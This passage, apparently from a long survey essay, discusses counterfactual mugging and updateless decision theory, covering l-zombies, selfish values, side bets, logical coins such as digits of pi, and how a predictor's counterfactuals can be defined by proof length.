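This is a hard case for updateless choice. Losing $100 for a principle is easy to accept, but here following it means killing everybody because they would have lived in some other course of events. Fallenstein accepts this, and anyone who pays Omega because the policy is best by the prior seems committed to it too.

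### Doubting that you exist

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* asks what a person would have to believe to reason like this once the situation has arisen. In its example, which is much like Schwarz's case, a near-perfect predictor blackmails you over an embarrassing secret, but would not have made the threat if it had expected you to refuse. That is a reason to become someone who refuses before any threat arrives, but a person who has already been threatened and had never thought about the matter needs a different reason. According to the essay, the available reasons are all claims about reality, such as that other branches exist in which your refusal helps, or that you may not exist.

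The essay's author is sympathetic to claims of this kind but rejects doubt about whether your experiences are happening. You have the experiences, so you should be very confident that somebody is having them. Such doubt would reproduce the updateless calculation only if you were completely agnostic about this, as if you had no evidence.

With Omega's usual sums, much less doubt is enough. If z is your credence that you are an l-zombie and that the coin really landed heads, paying is worth 10,000z − 100(1 − z), which is positive when z is above 1/101. With a reward of $101 instead of $10,000, z has to be above 0.497, which is close to complete agnosticism. But most people could not sincerely report even a one per cent doubt that they are having any experiences.

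A commenter under the essay replies that this doubt is unnecessary. An agent can be certain that it is having experiences and still choose by a rule that ignores this certainty, just as Dai's algorithm can be certain of tails and still score policies by the prior. This reply defends updateless choice, but it leaves l-zombies giving that choice little support. If you know that you exist, you also know that the coin landed tails and that no real person is waiting for the money. An updater can agree that the l-zombie would have mattered if the coin had landed heads.

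Another commenter thinks that a payer needs no unusual beliefs about reality, because someone can judge an act by whether it belongs to the most successful strategy. A third compares this with poker, where the best strategy is sometimes to roll dice and fold on certain results. Nobody thinks a player who folds must care about the games in which the dice fell differently. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because if a player's strategy is in equilibrium with an opponent's, all the moves that it mixes have the same expected value. Folding on those results therefore costs the player nothing on average, whereas paying Omega on tails costs $100.

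### A universe large enough to hold everyone

Fallenstein suspects that few or no l-zombies exist. If space is infinite and matter takes every physically possible arrangement somewhere, then every possible human brain exists somewhere. A similar conclusion would follow from the separate bubble universes that some theories of cosmic inflation predict, from quantum branches, or from the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that all mathematical structures exist.

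In such a universe, the person who hears "tails" is real somewhere, however the coin lands here. Elsewhere, a person with your history meets an Omega whose coin lands heads. Fallenstein thinks this strengthens the case for paying, because these other people reason as you do, and that reasoning earns some of them the reward.

In a large universe where Omega's offer occurs equally often with heads and tails, your payment is evidence that distant people just like you are receiving $10,000. As with a quantum coin, this is a reason to pay only if you follow EDT and care about those people. A logical coin has no such beneficiaries, because a fact of arithmetic is the same everywhere in the universe.

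### Updating as a kind of indifference

An updater who keeps the $100 normally explains that heads did not happen. Fallenstein shows that we can also describe this behaviour without the updater ever ruling out heads. The updater just doesn't care what happens in any world where they don't exist as a conscious observer of the evidence they have.

Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world w, and let u(w, π) be the utility there of following policy π. Let m(w) be one if somebody in w has the experience you are having, and zero otherwise. The expected utility of a policy after updating is

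Σ P(w) × m(w) × u(w, π) ÷ Σ P(w) × m(w).

The divisor is the prior probability that anyone has your experience. If it is the same for every policy, you can leave it out without changing which policy is best. What remains is an expected value by the prior, in which worlds without you count for nothing. For Omega's offer, a payer scores

0.5 × 1 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 × 10,000 = −50,

and a refuser scores zero. Dividing by the one half gives the updater's usual −$100. So nobody could tell from your refusal whether you had changed your probabilities or your concerns.

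Fallenstein then argues that this reading gives absurd advice when your choice affects whether you have the experience at all. In Fallenstein's example, Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a box with a button. Pressing it brings a horrifying penalty, though Fallenstein agrees that a loss of $1 would make the same point. Omega gives you the box only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press the button, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you wouldn't.

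Suppose humanity's two fates are equally likely and Omega is wrong 1% of the time. Of the people who have the box, 99% of those who would press live in a world where humanity flourished, compared with 1% of those who wouldn't. An updater who treats their own choice as evidence will therefore press the button. The indifferent agent presses it too, because the probability of getting the box, by which it divides, is one half under both policies and doesn't affect the comparison. But pressing saves nobody, because humanity's prior chances are even whatever your policy is, and a policy of pressing loses an average of 50 cents.

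This doesn't show that updating is the mistake. A follower of CDT updates on receiving the box, sees that the button has no effect on humanity, and doesn't press it. Only someone who both updates and follows EDT presses it, and the case has the same structure as the one in which a follower of EDT paid $100 million to avoid learning of a scandal. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* blames updating for that result, while many philosophers blame EDT. DiGiovanni, who both updates and follows EDT, accepts the result. He points out that if the predictor is perfect and the message has already been received, it is logically impossible to refuse and then find that there was no disaster, and that a follower of EDT who is warned in advance can commit to refusing.

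Fallenstein has a better objection to indifference as an account of updating. Adding the same amount to every utility should never affect a choice, since it doesn't change the differences between them. But suppose Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button. The indifferent agent assigns zero utility to not existing, so it presses if the world has positive utility and doesn't if the world has negative utility. Adding a constant to all the world's possible utilities can then reverse the decision. Ordinary updating doesn't use a value for not existing, so an indifferent agent does more than update.

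Someone might still have these preferences, and Fallenstein says that an updateless agent who does should act on them, since a decision theory doesn't dictate what an agent values. A commenter makes the same point about the original mugging, saying that if you value only what happens in the world you are in, you will keep the money even if you score policies by the prior. But Fallenstein doubts that anyone is selfish enough not to care about a version of themselves who was identical until five seconds ago.

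### Caring a little about what did not happen

Dai replied that people might fall somewhere in between. They could care less about worlds in which they don't exist without being completely indifferent to them. Let k be how much a dollar on the other outcome matters to you, compared with a dollar on the outcome you have seen. With a fair coin, you should pay when

0.5 × k × reward > 0.5 × cost,

or simply when k × reward is greater than the cost. In the original problem, k has to be above 0.01. Dai's example is an offer in which Omega asks for $100 and the reward is $101. A fully updateless agent still pays, because the policy makes an average of 50 cents, but anyone with a k below about 0.99 refuses.

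So feeling that you should pay in the original problem is weak evidence that you should choose entirely by the prior, because that feeling fits equally well with caring about the other outcome at 2% of the normal rate. An offer of $101 for $100 separates the two views, and far fewer people would feel any pull to accept it after losing. Some of those who feel no pull would dislike the bet even before the toss, since it is hardly better than even, so a low k can't explain all the reluctance.

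Dai also suggests that a person's values might have two parts: a concern for others that doesn't depend on what the person has observed, and a concern for themselves that changes with each observation. Such a person would side with Fallenstein when humanity's survival is at stake and with the updater when Omega offers them $101. Many people seem to feel roughly this way about the real world, where we ask them to be impartial about strangers' lives but not about their own money. It is less clear that they feel any impartial concern for strangers in a world that never existed.

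*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* doubts that anyone would care, even partially, about another reality without believing at gut level that it is real in some way. It calls the attempt to care without that belief a formal trick. If this is right, k measures how far a person believes in the other outcome, and someone who is sure that it is unreal should set k to zero.

### Selfish values and reflective consistency

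Before the toss, someone with a low k still has both outcomes in their future and cares equally about a dollar on either one. They would accept the offer of $101 for $100, but they know that on tails they will no longer want to pay. This gives them a reason to change themselves beforehand, so that they will pay.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai finds this conflict in selfishness itself. He describes three ways to design a selfish agent. One is to have the agent value its own perceptions, as AIXI does, an idealized mathematical model of a learning agent that no computer could run. Dai simplifies AIXI to an agent that considers only two environments, one where Omega's coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. Once the agent sees tails, it gives the tails environment a probability of one and refuses to pay.

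Another way is to start with an agent that cares about everyone and, after each observation, have it stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. This agent also refuses to pay, because on seeing tails it stops caring about whoever would have seen heads. Dai's remaining design permanently writes a detailed description of one individual into the agent's values when the agent is made. That agent can keep its values and choose updatelessly, since the description picks out the same individual on heads and tails. But people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so human selfishness can't have begun this way.

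For readers who don't see refusing Omega as a fault, Dai gives an example in which every outcome is real. You are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. You could turn out to be either copy, so before the copying you want the chooser to choose the two units for the other copy. This gets you one unit on average, compared with half a unit if the chooser is selfish. But a chooser as selfish as you are will take the one unit, so you would want to become less selfish before the copying.

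An artificial agent with changing values could fix the problem by freezing them as they are today. Dai thinks a person could instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations change their values, and might then want to rewind those values to an earlier state. If they rewind to before their first observation, nothing distinguishes them from anyone else, and they are no longer selfish at all. Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them or keep an inconsistent way of deciding.

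Dai had not settled the matter twelve years later. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he begins a list of unsolved problems with indexical values, which refer to whoever "I" happens to be and are not reflectively consistent. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent has no such values. An updateless agent may favour one copy over another, but its preference has to stay the same whatever it observes. People do seem to have indexical values, so it is hard to use the theory to work out what a selfish person should do.

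Commenting on DiGiovanni's post, Dai adds that agents who can modify themselves will mostly stop updating, and their descendants will inherit the change. Nearly every decision in the universe may then come from agents that don't update, which would be strange if updating were correct. DiGiovanni doesn't find this strange, because those agents were bound by their predecessors and he had no predecessor to bind him. This seems a fair answer, since a practice can be common among people who signed a contract without being required of people who didn't. Like the argument from self-modification, the inconsistency of selfish values gives people a reason to change before the toss, but it doesn't show that a selfish person who has already lost should pay.

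### When Omega asks on both outcomes

Chris Leong and a LessWrong poster called cousin_it independently thought of a version in which the payer receives the gain. Leong calls it the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
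|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, refusing is better by $100 if you hold fixed what your other self would do. But two selves who both refuse get nothing, while two who both pay get $9,900 each. This time refusers can't say that the payers' gain goes to someone who doesn't exist, because the payer ends up with $9,900 more than the refuser whichever way the coin lands.

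Leong uses the case to argue against a principle that seems to underlie refusing to pay in the original problem. The principle is that any fact you know before you decide must hold in every option you consider. You know that the coin landed heads, so you compare paying on heads with refusing on heads and ignore what you would do on tails. Anyone who reasons this way keeps the $100 on both outcomes and never gets a reward.

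A critic of the argument answered that you can pay in the symmetric version without giving up the principle. Suppose you see heads. Omega has already predicted what you would have done on tails, and since you would have reasoned the same way there, your choice now is excellent evidence about that prediction. You can therefore hold heads fixed and still expect $9,900 if you pay. You are acting for your own benefit in the world you are in, as a one-boxer does in Newcomb's problem. In the original mugging, paying brings no such benefit if you hold tails fixed, so you can consistently refuse there and pay in the symmetric version.

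This objection seems right. In the symmetric version, let c be the probability that your other self pays if you pay, minus the probability that they pay if you refuse. EDT recommends paying when 10,000c is greater than 100, that is, when c is above 0.01. Timeless decision theory also recommends paying if both choices come from the same computation. Both theories do so even though they update on the coin. CDT recommends refusing, because your payment doesn't cause your other self to do anything. So the symmetric version is an argument against ignoring the connection between the two choices, as Newcomb's problem already was, and a much weaker argument against updating.

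Leong conceded the point and looked for a repair. If Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, the two selves no longer face the same question, so you can't infer from paying one sum that you would have paid the other. But both sums are tiny beside $10,000, and a person who sees a reason to pay $100 will almost always see the same reason to pay $200. The critic had already compared this kind of difference to putting twins in rooms painted different colours. To break the connection between the two choices, Omega would need to ask for sums that lead you to reason quite differently, and you would then have less reason to expect a reward.

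If you on heads and you on tails are separate, selfish people, the symmetric offer is a trade in which each pays $100 and each gets $10,000. In the original, the person on tails pays and the person on heads receives the money but can do nothing in return. A selfish person can therefore accept the symmetric deal and see paying in the original as a gift.

### Betting on the coin first

Another argument from cousin_it tries to turn the original gamble into a certain gain. Suppose you can make a bet at even odds on Omega's coin before the toss. A refuser bets X dollars on heads, and so ends up with X on heads and −X on tails. A payer who wants to do better than this refuser bets X − 5,050 on heads. If that number is negative, the payer is betting on tails. The payer then ends up with

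10,000 + (X − 5,050) = 4,950 + X on heads, and

−(X − 5,050) − 100 = 4,950 − X on tails.

The payer finishes $4,950 ahead of the refuser on both outcomes. In the simplest case, the refuser makes no bet and gets nothing, while the payer bets $5,050 on tails at even odds and has $4,950 however the coin lands. No refuser can finish ahead of a payer on both outcomes, because even-odds bets only move money between the outcomes, and a payer's results on the two add up to $9,900, compared with zero for a refuser.

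The bet also removes the need for a prior. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads sells for h dollars. A payer who sells 10,100 of these tickets makes 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars whichever way the coin lands. This is the expected value of being a payer, with the market price in place of the probability of heads. So a payer who can bet at even odds makes the $4,950 without needing any opinion about the coin.

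Leong objected that Omega gives no warning. Someone who knew enough to make the side bet could also have signed a contract to pay, and nearly everyone agrees that they should sign one. The bet makes that commitment even more attractive, because it lets a cautious person get the $4,950 without risk. But the bet can't help someone who first hears of the offer after the coin has landed.

A person who made the bet still has to decide whether to pay after seeing tails. They have just won $5,050, and an updater will want to keep all of it by refusing to pay the $100. But Omega would have foreseen the refusal and paid nothing on heads, where the bet loses $5,050. An updater who can't commit to paying should not make the bet, and so misses the gain available to people who can commit.

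### Gains for the chooser and gains for other possible selves

Demski distinguishes two kinds of case in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In what he calls all-upside cases, you do better in your actual situation by choosing as you would have chosen earlier. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which you have enough computing power to work out the prediction before you choose. If you work it out and then treat it as settled, you take both boxes, and a predictor who knows you reason this way leaves the large one empty. If you choose as you would have before the calculation, you take only the large box and find it full.

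Demski calls counterfactual mugging a mixed-upside case. The gain goes to other possible selves that the person choosing no longer believes in. Whether paying is better in expectation depends entirely on the prior, so calling it better is much more subjective than in an all-upside case.

A reader replied that in both kinds of case the gains go to a different possible self. In counterfactual mugging, the person who is asked exists whatever they choose, whereas in Agent Simulates Predictor a different choice can prevent the situation they are in from arising. Demski agreed and restated his distinction as one between commitments. An all-upside commitment rules out some possible worlds and is certainly an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

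Parfit's hitchhiker belongs with the all-upside cases. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads people perfectly will take you to town only if you will pay $100 when you get there. Paying gains you nothing once you are in town, so an updater would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves the updater in the desert. Payers survive and are $100 poorer, and they would not have done better as refusers in any outcome.

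We can sort the other cases by comparing two policies on each outcome. The first two rows of the table assume perfect prediction.

| Case | Better policy by the prior | Where it does better | Where it does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | Always, by a rescue for $100 | Nowhere |
| Blackmail over a secret | Refuse | Always, by avoiding the threat | Nowhere |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Pay on both outcomes | Heads and tails, by $9,900 | Nowhere |
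| Mugging with a side bet of $5,050 | Bet and pay | Heads and tails, by $4,950 | Nowhere |
| Original mugging | Pay | Heads, by $10,000 | Tails, by $100 |

This suggests a middle position, on which you follow an earlier policy if it is better on every outcome but never accept a loss on the outcome you have seen for the sake of one you haven't. Demski thinks this position is possible and mentions a proposal, asymptotic decision theory, that handled the all-upside cases but not the mixed ones. He doubts that any natural theory would handle the mixed cases but not the all-upside ones. A commenter on the post objects that anyone who can modify themselves today will want to pay in the mixed cases too, so an agent that holds the middle position will soon abandon it.

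The middle position also has an odd result in the mugging itself. With the side bet in place, paying is part of a policy that is better on both outcomes, so you should pay on tails. Without the bet, you should refuse. Yet in both cases you do the same thing, which is to hand over $100 after the toss is finished and get nothing back for it.

If the driver misreads one person in a hundred, paying is no longer better in every outcome, because a misread payer is left in the desert and a misread refuser gets a free ride. You then have to weigh the 99 cases against the one, as a payer in counterfactual mugging weighs heads against tails. If you accept only policies that can never do worse, you can't justify paying a driver who sometimes makes mistakes.

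You could replace that requirement with a test of whether the people who pay have received the benefit. Everyone who pays the fallible driver was rescued because they were going to pay, while nobody who pays Omega on tails has received anything. This gives a person who would pay the driver a principled reason to refuse Omega. But it isn't an updater's reason, because once they reach town, the rescue no longer depends on whether they pay. They are already willing to pay for a benefit they would keep if they refused, and they differ from people who pay Omega only in requiring that they received the benefit themselves.

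## What changes when the coin is a mathematical fact

If Omega uses a mathematical fact in place of a coin toss, the result could not have been otherwise, whereas even a deterministic coin could have landed heads. Paying is then the best policy only under a prior that assigns some probability to something impossible.

Nesov proposed this version in September 2009. Omega tells you it has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for the usual payment. If it is odd, Omega gives you the usual reward, provided it predicts you would have paid had the digit been even. Nesov thought this was essentially the original problem. He wanted it to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way while a truth of logic could not have been different. In both cases, he argued, you plan for a situation before you know whether it is possible,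 and Omega responds to the plan.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also uses a digit of pi in his version of counterfactual mugging, where the cost is $1,000 and the reward is $1 million. He wants to make it harder to justify paying out of concern for versions of yourself in other quantum branches or other possible worlds. Pi has the same digits in every branch, so a follower of EDT who cares about all branches, and would pay on a quantum coin, seems to have no other version of themselves who would benefit here. Carlsmith is not sure of this, because if the digit Omega looked at was selected randomly, other versions of you may have faced a different one.

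The even odds behind the $4,950 reflect only what people know, as with any bet on a digit of pi. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and observes that most of us give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. We do so although nobody has proved that pi is normal, which would imply that its digits all occur equally often in the long run. Even then, we couldn't work out any particular digit from such a proof.

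These odds break the standard rules of probability, which require anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them. No real agent can meet that requirement. A commenter on cousin_it's 2012 post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagines a safe that contains the answer to an ordinary factual question and that you can open once you have solved a mathematical problem. Your ignorance of what is in the safe and your ignorance of the mathematics feel exactly alike, and it would be strange if you could bet on one but not the other.

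### Writing the program before computing the digit

To argue for paying, cousin_it imagines a program that has to write a successor, which will then face Omega. The first program can't compute the digit, but the successor will have enough computing power to do so. The first program will get whatever the successor wins or loses, and all that matters about the successor is whether it pays when asked. Writing one that pays is like taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950, so the first program writes a successor that pays.

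The successor then computes the digit, finds that it is even, and pays, even though Omega might as well be asking it for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose instead that the first program writes no successor but becomes fast enough to compute the digit itself. If it then refuses to pay, it does what it would have prevented a successor from doing. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a post about a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same conflict. A "stupid" agent that cannot compute the coin should pay, and a "smart" agent that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should apparently refuse. Yet if the stupid agent were asked to write a smart one, it would write one that pays.

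In the workshop post, the agent keeps its old odds after it has learned the digit, but uses them to choose a program to run rather than the final answer. This avoids a likely way to lose money on other bets. If somebody offered the agent an even bet of $100 on the parity of the same digit and it chose its answer using odds of one half, it would have no reason to prefer even to odd, although it could calculate the parity and be sure of winning.

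| Program | Average from a straight bet of $100 | Average from Omega's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Act without computing the digit (pay if asked) | $0 | $4,950 |
| Compute the digit, then do what is best given the result | $100 | $0 |

For the straight bet, the agent runs a program that computes the digit. For Omega's offer, it runs a program that pays whatever the digit is. With physical coins, you can safely update when your payoff in each situation depends only on what you do in that situation, and the same rule applies here.

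Like other arguments from self-modification, this one gives an agent that has already learned the result no new reason to pay. Paying also requires more of the agent than it does with a physical coin. As cousin_it points out, the agent would have to keep caring about worlds where arithmetic comes out differently, and accept bargains that help copies of itself there, even after working out that no such worlds exist. A commenter thinks this is a confusion, because agents care about what statements describe, not about the statements themselves. If a false statement of arithmetic describes nothing, the agent has nothing to care about.

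### Paperclips and staples

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) describes a case in which refusing seems to lose you much more. You care only about how many paperclips exist, and somebody else cares only about staples. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi and used it to decide what kind of universe to make and which of you will control it.

| Millionth digit | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
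|---|---|---|
| Odd | You | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | The staples maximizer | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

Omega tells you that the digit is odd, and your own calculation confirms it. You therefore have control and can make 10¹⁰ paperclips. The staples maximizer then asks you to hand over control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which whichever of you got control gave it to the other. That deal would have raised your expected number of paperclips from 0.5 × 10¹⁰ to 0.5 × 10²⁰.

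If you hand over control now, there will be no paperclips. Dai asks whether you should, and finds both answers uncomfortable. If you should, we apparently have to honour deals we would have made before we learned what we now know, and he wonders how far this goes. If you shouldn't, he asks whether you should also have turned the deal down before you knew the digit, when it looked like an extraordinarily good bet.

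The possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss that the deal is worth signing in advance whenever the probability of an even digit is above about one in ten billion. Someone who had already computed the digit by a method that fails once in a billion times, and got an odd result, should still sign. They would give up almost 10¹⁰ expected paperclips in return for 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰, or 10¹¹. So even a person who knows the digit by ordinary standards may want to commit to the deal if they still can.

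In the comments, Nesov argued at first that you should keep control. Two parties who make a joint plan should use everything they both know, and both can compute the digit. Both therefore know that the universe in which the staples maximizer would repay you doesn't exist, so it has nothing to offer. With a physical coin, the people on heads and tails see different results, so neither result is common knowledge between them. Nesov later said that seeing a coin tells you which of several possible situations you are in, while computing a digit tells you which situations there are.

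Dai then asked what Nesov would do if Omega described the setup before he could compute the digit and offered to replace him with an agent that would later hand over control. At even odds Nesov should accept, and Dai asked what decision theory would refuse. Nesov replied that he no longer knew how to decide in such cases. It bothered him that learning the digit makes the prospects worse whatever the digit is, since the winner can then get only 10¹⁰ and the loser nothing. He changed his mind twice more in the same discussion.

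Nesov's first argument for keeping control depends on what the parties know when they choose, and he doesn't explain why their knowledge at that point is what matters. If they make their plan before either can compute the digit, their shared knowledge supports the deal. This is the familiar disagreement about whether to choose based on what you knew earlier or what you know now, although Nesov's distinction gives someone who pays on a physical coin a reason to treat a mathematical one differently.

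Dai gives a more practical example, in which two people are building an AI together and want it to pursue different goals. They could agree now on a fixed weighted average of their goals. But they don't yet know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it will achieve each goal, and the weights will probably look wrong once they find out. They could instead have the AI work out a fair compromise later, when it knows these things. By then the facts may heavily favour one of them, and whoever knows they have the advantage has less reason to share it.

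### From a distant digit to zero

One of Nesov's readers asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, the smallest non-negative integer, or just 0. In the last case, Omega would ask you for $100 because 0 is even, after promising you $10,000 if 0 had been odd. Hardly anyone would want to pay. But the parity of 0 and the parity of the digit are equally necessary facts, so anyone who pays on the digit has to explain why it should be treated differently.

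Nesov answered that the two cases differ only in degree. Your knowledge of a distant digit affects little else that you believe, so you can imagine the digit being different without changing your other beliefs. The fact that 0 is even is connected to nearly everything you know about numbers, so it is much harder to say what you would think or do if 0 were not even. This explains why the question about 0 is more confusing, but not why you should refuse to pay.

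A better explanation is that nobody who understood Omega's offer was ever unsure about 0. Under any prior such a person has held, accepting the offer means a certain loss of $100, so they would never have signed a contract to accept it. A commenter on cousin_it's post makes this point about a coin as simple as "1 ≠ 1". Even a CDT agent with time to commit beforehand would not commit to paying on it, so it isn't clear that an updateless agent should pay either. On this view, an agent may treat the coin as uncertain if somebody was unsure about it when a commitment was still possible. For an artificial agent, that person could be its programmer. A commenter on Dai's post suggests that an AI may treat the millionth digit as uncertain if its programmers did.

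This rule removes the most absurd cases, but it makes the answer depend on the agent's past. Many children who have just learned about even numbers hesitate over whether 0 is even. An adult would apparently have to pay Omega only if they had once hesitated too. Which facts count as trivial also changes as agents become more capable. An ordinary computer finds the 10,000th digit of pi, Nesov's example, almost instantly, so that digit is a trivial fact to anyone with a computer.

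Most mathematical questions fall between open and obvious, because a little work shifts the odds without settling the answer. In a comment on his own post *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski describes a coin that depends on whether a large number is prime. He asks how many rules of thumb about primes you should apply before you judge the bet.

Which facts about the number you take into account can reverse the decision. Suppose Omega picks a hundred-digit number. If it isn't prime, Omega asks you for $100. If it is prime, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid in the other case. Paying is the better policy when the probability of a prime is above 1/101. About one in 230 numbers of this size is prime, so before you look at the number you should plan to refuse. If you notice that it is odd, the probability doubles to about one in 115, which is still too low. If you also check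 that it isn't divisible by three, the probability rises to about one in 77, and you should plan to pay. A more thorough test would show that the number isn't prime and that paying gains you nothing. Anyone who defends paying therefore has to explain why you should use the two easy tests and ignore the third.

Demski sees no clear line between using too little mathematics and using too much. An agent that ignores too much of it can't understand Omega's offer and may do something random, while one that uses too much will refuse to pay. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he calls this a real trade-off, because an agent that wants to pay on coins that are easier to compute has to choose its policy while it still takes crazier possibilities seriously. How long an agent should think before it chooses is a question about priors in general, and it arises for physical coins too.

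### What Omega predicts you would do

A commenter called jacobt raised a different objection, that the problem isn't well defined. Suppose the digit is in fact odd. To decide whether you get the reward, Omega has to know what you would have done if the digit had been even and you had checked it. But there is no possible situation in which you correctly compute this digit and get an even number, so there seems to be nothing for Omega to predict.

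A physical coin doesn't have this problem because people can see it land either way. Defenders of the mathematical version have to explain what Omega's "would" means, and have given several answers.

In the simplest version, Omega imagines lying to you and works out what you would do if it told you that the digit was even. If you take Omega's word, this question has a definite answer, which Omega can find by running a copy of your mind on the false sentence. The answer is also definite if you check the digit, but then you can beat the game, as the results for four policies show.

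| Policy of someone who checks | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the check shows | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the check contradicts Omega | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Pay only if the check confirms what Omega said | −$100 | $0 | −$50 |
| Refuse whatever the check shows | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best policy is to pay only when you catch Omega in a lie. Omega never lies to you outside its own predictions, so you never actually pay. Because this policy requires no sacrifice for an impossible world, this version of the offer can't test whether anyone should make such a sacrifice.

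Another answer is that your check malfunctions. In Nesov's description, Omega copies your program, finds the part that computes the digit's parity, replaces the result with "even", and runs the rest. This defeats the trick of paying only when you catch a lie, because the altered copy's check agrees with Omega, so the copy refuses to pay and you get no reward.

Dai noticed that surgery gives agents an ordinary reason to pay. If your check shows an even digit, either the digit really is even or you are the altered copy. You can't tell which, so you should act as if you didn't know the digit. This is the simulation argument with a tampered calculation instead of a false report about a coin. It only requires you to believe that you may be wrong about the digit, not that the digit could have been different. jacobt saw this as a drawback because it turns a problem about mathematics into one about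 whether to trust your own mind.

It is also unclear which computations surgery should alter. An agent might compute the parity by two unrelated methods and pay only if the results disagree. They never do, so it refuses every real request. But if Omega recognises only one of the methods and alters its result, the copy finds a disagreement and pays, and the original gets $10,000 when the digit is odd. A second agent that uses one method and always refuses gets nothing. Both agents refuse whenever Omega really asks, but Omega treats them differently because their programs are written differently. This violates the fairness condition that Demski and colleagues needed to prove that updateless agents keep their own rule.

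A third answer, which cousin_it favoured, defines "would" by the length of proofs. In ordinary logic, a false assumption implies everything, so the false claim that the digit is even implies both that you pay and that you refuse. But the two proofs may have very different lengths. Take an agent that computes the digit and pays if it is even. Assuming the digit is even, you can prove in a few lines that the agent pays, because you can follow its program without computing the digit. To prove that it refuses, you have to compute the digit, find that it is odd, and derive the refusal from the contradiction. Omega should go by the shorter proof and conclude that this agent would pay.

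On this definition, an agent can't count as both paying and refusing if the digit is hard enough to calculate. If there were short proofs of both from the assumption that the digit is even, the contradiction would give a short proof that it isn't even, and by hypothesis there is no such proof. The definition also avoids the faults of the other answers in simple cases. It doesn't require Omega to lie or a calculator to be broken, and it covers every calculation of the digit, inside the agent or outside. Someone who pays only if they catch Omega lying gets nothing, because there is a short proof that they refuse under the assumption that Omega is right.

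The definition works less well when the fact is easy to prove. One critic asked why Omega should penalise an agent just because it can't make the proof about itself shorter than the proof about pi. The reply was that a logical coin is supposed to be harder to settle than simple statements about the agent. This gives a second reason for treating 0 differently. The proof that 0 isn't odd is so short that no proof about what you might do "if 0 were odd" is short by comparison.

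*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* replaces the all-or-nothing comparison with weights. Each possible conclusion gets a weight that depends on the length of its proof, and that weight is divided by the total for all the competing conclusions. For example, if the weight halved with every extra line, a conclusion with a ten-line proof would get more than 99.9% of the total against a rival with a twenty-line proof. This is meant to favour natural proofs over spurious ones, which simulate the agent completely, show that it doesn't take the action in question, and then derive absurdities from the assumption that it does.

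Updateless agents can't leave this problem to Omega, because they face it in their own reasoning. An agent whose program makes it pay has to consider what would follow if it refused, even though refusing is as impossible, given the program, as an even digit being odd. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks which laws of logic fail in such a case and what else changes with them, and allows that the question may have no meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident in *Functional Decision Theory*, calling the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They also say an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different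 output.

The example of the mathematicians is encouraging, but it isn't quite the same as Omega's offer. Nobody has settled the twin prime conjecture, so people who ask what would follow if it were false are considering a possibility that hasn't been ruled out. Someone whom Omega asks for money already knows the digit. It's less clear what mathematicians would mean by asking what would follow if a theorem they had proved were false. Perhaps they would mean setting the proof aside and reasoning as they did before they had it.

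Omega can avoid the difficulty in the same way, by making its prediction before anybody knows the digit. Suppose everyone is limited to 10⁵ steps of computation today, which is too few to learn anything about the 10¹⁰th digit of pi, but everyone will be able to compute the digit tomorrow. Today, Omega estimates the probability that you will pay $1 tomorrow, given that the digit is odd. If the digit turns out to be even, Omega gives you $10 with that probability. If it is odd, you may pay the $1 or refuse. If you would pay and Omega predicts this correctly, your expected gain today is 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1, or $4.50. Omega doesn't lie or alter anybody's mind, and its estimate makes sense because, as far as anyone knows today, the digit could be odd. This seems to answer jacobt's objection, at least for digits that are hard to compute. The choice is still as difficult as before, since tomorrow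 you may know that the digit is odd and that you will gain nothing by paying.

### An agent that searches for proofs

In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, cousin_it tried to formalize the case for paying with a small model in which both the agent and the predictor rely on proofs. The agent can search all short proofs. The predictor can use medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent completely, and there is a short proof that they are enough. Only a long proof can determine the coin's value.

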